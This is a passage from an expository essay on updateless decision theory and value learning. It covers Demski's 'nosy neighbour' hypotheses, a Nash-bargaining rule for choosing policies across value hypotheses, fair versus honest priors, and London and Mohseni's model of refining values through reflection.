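The best policy is to learn what humans value and provide it. The observation selects an entry in this policy, as the sky did for the umbrella agent, and leaves the machine's utility function unchanged. The problem also meets the two conditions that let the patient solve each branch separately, so multiplying the value of rainbows by 10 would not change the best policy. The machine doesn't need to know how the value of rainbows compares with that of puppies.

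### Values that reach into other branches

This result depends on each hypothesis assigning value only to what happens in its own branch. Demski calls a hypothesis a "nosy neighbour" if it also assigns value to what happens in branches where humans value something else. For example, humans who value rainbows might want the machine to make rainbows even in the branch where humans value puppies. Demski credits Diffractor with discovering and naming the problem.

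Although a utility function scores one world at a time, it can still count rainbows in another, because a world can contain facts about other worlds, such as what the machine would have done if humans had valued something else. Someone in the puppy branch might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow branch. Even without a simulation, mathematics includes descriptions of both branches, and a person who cares about abstract patterns, such as those in a mathematical model like the Game of Life, already has nosy values. Omega could produce the same effect by simulating the rainbow branch and creating or destroying puppies depending on what it finds.

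Suppose both hypotheses care about the two branches equally:

| Policy | Worth if humans value rainbows | Worth if humans value puppies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Make what humans value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The updateless machine now always makes rainbows, even after seeing that humans value puppies. In either branch, making rainbows instead of puppies raises expected utility by 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 90 = 5, so what the machine sees doesn't affect its choice.

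Milder nosiness would do less harm. Suppose that, under each hypothesis, the other branch has only a fraction n of the weight of the hypothesis's own branch. Making rainbows in the puppy branch then gains 50n and loses 45, so the machine acts against its observation only if n is above 0.9.

### No common scale

The machine chose rainbows because 100 is more than 90, but it is unclear what this comparison means. Suppose we double every number under the puppy hypothesis. This doesn't change the preferences of someone who values puppies, but always making puppies is now worth 180 and always making rainbows is still worth 100, so the machine makes puppies in both branches.

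Counterfactual mugging also needed an exchange rate between branches, but there the agent wanted dollars in both, so it could ask how many dollars on tails it would give up for one on heads. Here, what is valuable under one hypothesis is worthless under the other. The machine's utility function sets an exchange rate because it assigns every world a number, but the designers had to choose that rate, and learning what humans value won't tell them whether they chose well.

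An improbable hypothesis can therefore determine what the machine does if the values involved are large enough. Suppose the designers give rainbows a probability of only 1 per cent but value a universe of them at 10,000. If both hypotheses are fully nosy, always making rainbows is worth 0.01 × 20,000 = 200, compared with 189.1 for making whatever humans value and 178.2 for always making puppies. The machine therefore makes rainbows even in the 99 cases out of 100 where it sees that humans value puppies.

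Demski rejects giving nosy hypotheses a probability of zero because human values may well be nosy. A commenter suggested a simpler fix: tell the machine to make its output match the pattern it observes locally instead of maximising that pattern everywhere. This would prevent the problem, but it would be a mistake if humans do care about other branches. Another commenter disliked Demski's term "nice neighbours" for hypotheses under which only their own branch matters, because such neighbours don't mind if everyone around them is being tortured.

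### A bargain between hypotheses

Demski's proposal is to treat the choice of policy as a bargain. It has three steps.

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses about what is valuable, here rainbows and puppies.
2. Work out what an updateful agent would do. This is the fallback policy, which the machine follows if the bargain yields nothing better.
3. For each policy, calculate how much it gains over the fallback under each hypothesis, and choose the policy for which the product of these gains is greatest.

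The last step is the game theorist John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. Demski gives a plain version of the product and one that weights each hypothesis H by its probability. Writing f for the fallback and EU(π | H) for the expected utility of policy π if H is true, the weighted version chooses the policy that maximises

Π [EU(π | H) − EU(f | H)]^P(H), multiplied over all hypotheses H.

The probability is an exponent because multiplying a gain by it would change every policy's product by the same factor, which wouldn't affect the choice. For the same reason, utilities under different hypotheses don't need a common scale. Suppose we multiply utility under one hypothesis by a positive number a and add a constant c. Subtracting the fallback cancels c and leaves the gain a times as large. Every policy's product is then multiplied by a^P(H), so the policies stay in the same order. This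 is branch rescaling applied to hypotheses, and unlike the weighted sum, the product ranks policies the same way after rescaling even when the hypotheses are nosy.

This argument takes the fallback as given. In Demski's example, rescaling doesn't alter the fallback, because the machine becomes certain of what humans value and makes it. But suppose the machine is only 80 per cent sure that humans value puppies. An updateful machine that maximises expected utility would compare 0.8 × 90 = 72 for puppies with 0.2 × 100 = 20 for rainbows, and make puppies. If we multiplied the utility of rainbows by 10, it would make rainbows instead, so the fallback would depend on how the two utility scales compare. Thompson sampling, which Demski also suggests, avoids this. The machine would pick a hypothesis at random according to its revised probability and act as if it were true, so it would make puppies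 80 per cent of the time on either scale.

### A worked example

With the nosy figures above, the bargain only prevents the machine from always making rainbows. The fallback is to make what humans value, which is worth 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Making more rainbows in total means making fewer puppies, so no policy is better under both hypotheses. The machine can therefore keep to the fallback, although making the opposite of what humans value ties with it.

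A gain under both hypotheses is possible only if something is easier to make in one branch than in the other. Suppose it rains more in the puppy branch, so a universe of rainbows there is worth 200 under the rainbow hypothesis instead of 100. Suppose also that the machine can divide its effort within a branch, and that value is proportional to effort.

| Rainbow branch | Puppy branch | Worth if humans value rainbows | Worth if humans value puppies | Expected utility |
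|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbows | Puppies (fallback) | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Rainbows | Rainbows | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| Puppies | Rainbows | 200 | 90 | 145 |
| Puppies | ¾ rainbows, ¼ puppies | 150 | 112.5 | 131.25 |

Ordinary updateless choice leads to the second row, which has the highest expected utility, and the bargain leads to the last. If the machine makes only puppies in the rainbow branch and devotes a share r of the puppy branch to rainbows, the gains over the fallback are 200r − 100 and 90(1 − r). Their product is greatest at r = 3/4, where the gains are 50 and 22.5. If the designers had multiplied every puppy figure by ten, ordinary updateless choice would lead to making puppies in both branches, but the bargain would not change.

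The exponents matter when the hypotheses aren't equally likely. If rainbows had a prior probability of 80 per cent, the weighted product would give 90 per cent of the puppy branch to rainbows, while the plain product would still give them 75 per cent.

The exponents also stop an arbitrary division of the prior from affecting the result. Suppose someone splits the puppy hypothesis into two equally likely parts that differ only in the result of an irrelevant coin flip. The plain product counts the puppy gain twice and reduces the rainbows' share to two thirds. The weighted product leaves it at three quarters, because the two parts share the original probability.

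The chosen policy is uncomfortable because, if humans value rainbows, they get a universe containing only puppies, and their rainbows are in a branch that isn't actual. This is a good trade for people whose values really are nosy. Anyone else would feel like the agent in counterfactual mugging, who pays on tails for the sake of a gain on heads. The policy protects the values in each hypothesis only as that hypothesis describes them, so it matters a great deal whether the designers have described the nosiness correctly.

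### A fair prior and an honest one

The bargain is Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy does better under one hypothesis without doing worse under another. By the complete-class theorems, it therefore maximises expected utility for some prior. Demski calls this the fair prior, and calls the prior that describes the designers' beliefs the honest prior. In the worked example, the honest prior gives each hypothesis 50 per cent, while the fair prior gives about 31 per cent to rainbows and 69 per cent to puppies. Under the fair prior, rainbows and puppies are equally valuable in the puppy branch, so the product is still needed to choose how to divide that branch between them.

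Demski takes this as a difference from Garrabrant's geometric rationality, which violates the axioms of expected utility. The difference seems smaller than Demski suggests. Each of Alice and Bob's choices also maximised some weighted sum, but no single weight fitted both. The fair prior varies between problems too. Without the extra rain, for example, it would give rainbows about 47 per cent.

Some readers will object to using any prior except the honest one. In Demski's earlier essay, *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*, an imagined opponent says that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior. A commenter on that essay doubted that priors are purely subjective, but thought that working out what they should be was a task for philosophy and had little to do with learning. Demski holds that uncertainty about values can be recast as uncertainty about the correct prior, by including the correct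 values among the facts about the world. When asked whether the correct prior would then depend on one's values, he replied that preferences already depend on both probability and utility, and that under updateless theory a probability feels more like a measure of how much the agent cares about a branch.

### Is it a mistake to make only rainbows?

A commenter thought always making rainbows was the right answer in the nosy example. If utility doesn't depend on which branch the machine is in under either hypothesis, there is no point in finding out the branch, and rainbows take fewer resources to make.

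Demski agreed with this, provided that an even split between rainbows and puppies best describes what people prefer. But if the split describes their uncertainty about values they already have, he thinks the machine should serve those true values, whichever they are. If people turn out to love puppies, always making rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe. The commenter replied that under either hypothesis people care about both branches equally, which seems to make the distinction irrelevant.

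Demski thinks the disagreement is about whether to maximise an explicit estimate of expected utility even when one knows another option is better by one's true values. He believes the bargain is such an option and compares his reasoning to frequentist statistics, which looks for methods with guarantees that hold whatever the true value is.

The bargain is guaranteed to be better only than the updateful fallback. In the worked example, it beats the fallback whichever hypothesis is true, but it doesn't beat always making rainbows if humans value rainbows, because it then gives them 150 instead of 300. Designers who trust the figures as measurements on one scale, and who are neutral about risk, have no reason to accept that loss. The commenter's case needs the same trust, however, since "cheaper" means that a universe of rainbows is worth more than a universe of puppies. If 100 and 90 come from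 scales that nobody knows how to compare, the sum that favours rainbows is arbitrary, and a guarantee under each hypothesis is more attractive.

The commenter also suggested that always making rainbows seems wrong because people aren't really uncertain in this way. People want to follow a good process for working out their values, and a well-built machine would follow that process instead of calculating an average. This may be true of people, but the designers would still have to specify the process.

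### Where the product fails

The bargain can break down if two hypotheses are exact opposites. Suppose the designers give a small probability to humans valuing paperclips and an equally small one to humans hating them just as much. A policy that makes more paperclips than the fallback gains under one hypothesis what it loses under the other. A policy that makes the same number gains nothing under either, so the whole product is zero. The machine is then indifferent between the fallback and the policy that was better for both rainbows and puppies.

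A commenter asked whether one such pair is enough to prevent any policy from improving on the fallback under every hypothesis, and Demski agreed that it is. The same problem arises if the designers consider so many hypotheses that every utility function has its opposite, which he expects to be common with machine learning methods. He suggests that the policy might only need to be Pareto-optimal for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes human values. Choosing the coalition would reintroduce some of the judgement that the product was meant to avoid.

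Another comment pointed out that the product of two losses is positive. In the worked example, a machine that makes nothing loses 100 under one hypothesis and 90 under the other. The plain product is 9,000, far above the best bargain's 1,125. The remedy is to consider only policies that are at least as good as the fallback under every hypothesis, as Nash's solution ordinarily requires.

The same comment raised the concern that if expected values are below 1, the exponents give improbable hypotheses more weight. This seems to be a mistake. Multiplying all the gains by 1,000 would raise them above 1 without changing how the policies rank, so it can't matter whether they are above or below 1.

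### How finely to divide the prior

Demski later sketched a more general use for this bargain in the essay that proposed his calibration conditions. The designers' uncertainty about values divides the worlds into parts, and the finer the division, the more updateful the agent. If the agent is certain what it values, there is only one part, so the product has a single factor. Subtracting the fallback then doesn't affect which policy is best, and the agent maximises expected utility from its prior as usual. In the finest division, every fact about the world is also a fact about what is worth wanting.

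In counterfactual mugging, an agent with one part pays because paying has an expected value of $4,950. An agent that thinks the coin's result partly determines what it should care about puts heads and tails in separate parts, with refusing as the fallback. Paying gains $10,000 if the coin landed heads but loses $100 if it landed tails, so the agent refuses because paying is worse than the fallback in the tails part. Demski accepts this as a legitimate preference for an agent that wants its utility in the real world rather than another one. This preference gives the updateful agent a reason to refuse that doesn't require forgetting the heads branch.

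The division also determines which branches the agent compares, because it adds up utilities on one scale only within a part. Between parts, it checks only whether each does better than the fallback. In transparent Newcomb, the agent needed to know that a full large box was worth far more than an empty one. If it puts "I see a full box" and "I see an empty box" in separate parts, it never makes this comparison. Taking both boxes is best within each part, so the agent takes both and earns $11,000 on average instead of $990,010.

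Even the finest division doesn't make the agent completely updateful, though Demski says it would. In the symmetric mugging, Omega asks for money whichever way the coin lands. If an updateful agent would refuse, paying gains $9,900 in each part. Pareto optimality therefore requires the agent to pay, however finely it divides the worlds. Demski says the picture isn't fully worked out and that he isn't certain of the details.

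### Learning about values by reflection

Demski's designers know from the start that the answer is rainbows or puppies, but people who reflect on their values often discover distinctions they hadn't considered. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends Jeffrey-Bolker theory to cover such discoveries. The agent begins with coarse options and can refine an option by splitting it into more specific versions. It then assigns each version a probability and a utility.

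The agent can't know in advance what it will discover, but a reflection principle requires an option's current utility to equal the utility the agent expects it to have after refinement. Suppose a universe of puppies is the agent's best option, with a utility of 90. The agent expects to discover two equally likely kinds of puppy universe, worth 120 and 60, but doesn't yet know how they differ. The average is still 90, but once the agent can tell them apart, it can choose the one worth 120. London and Mohseni prove that refining a best option has strictly positive expected value if the principle holds, refining doesn't itself reduce utility, and the agent thinks the versions might differ in value. If each refinement does reduce utility by a fixed amount, and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent should continue until the next expected gain is smaller than that amount.

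The theorem resembles Good's result about free information, with reflection taking the place of the test. It depends heavily on the reflection principle, which rules out an agent that expects to be predictably wrong after thinking longer, one of the exceptions Diffractor noted to the argument for waiting. The principle also assumes a common scale, because an agent can't average the utilities it might have after refinement unless they are all in the same units as its present ones.

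However, refinement can sometimes make a common scale unnecessary. London and Mohseni consider an agent whose two values favour different options. If one option turns out to have a version that is best by both values, the agent can choose it without deciding how much each value counts. For example, Demski's machine might discover that it can put rainbows over fields of puppies without making fewer of either. His example excludes this by assuming that the machine must choose between rainbows and puppies, and reflection may not always find such an option.

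The same thing can happen between people. An arborist and a baker both want a rare orange, and at first they see only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. On reflection, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. Suppose each values the part they want at 10 and the rest at nothing, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains. Splitting everything in half gives each 5, for a product of 25, while giving the arborist the seeds and the baker the rind gives each 10, for a product of 100.

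An updateless agent couldn't list these discoveries in its policy beforehand, because it lacks the concepts to describe them. They are unplanned observations in Diffractor's sense. The agent could still decide from its prior to spend time reflecting and to act on the result. But in London and Mohseni's model, the refined utilities replace the old ones, so the agent judges its options by values it didn't have when it started. Demski's machine instead scores every policy with figures its designers fixed before it observed anything.
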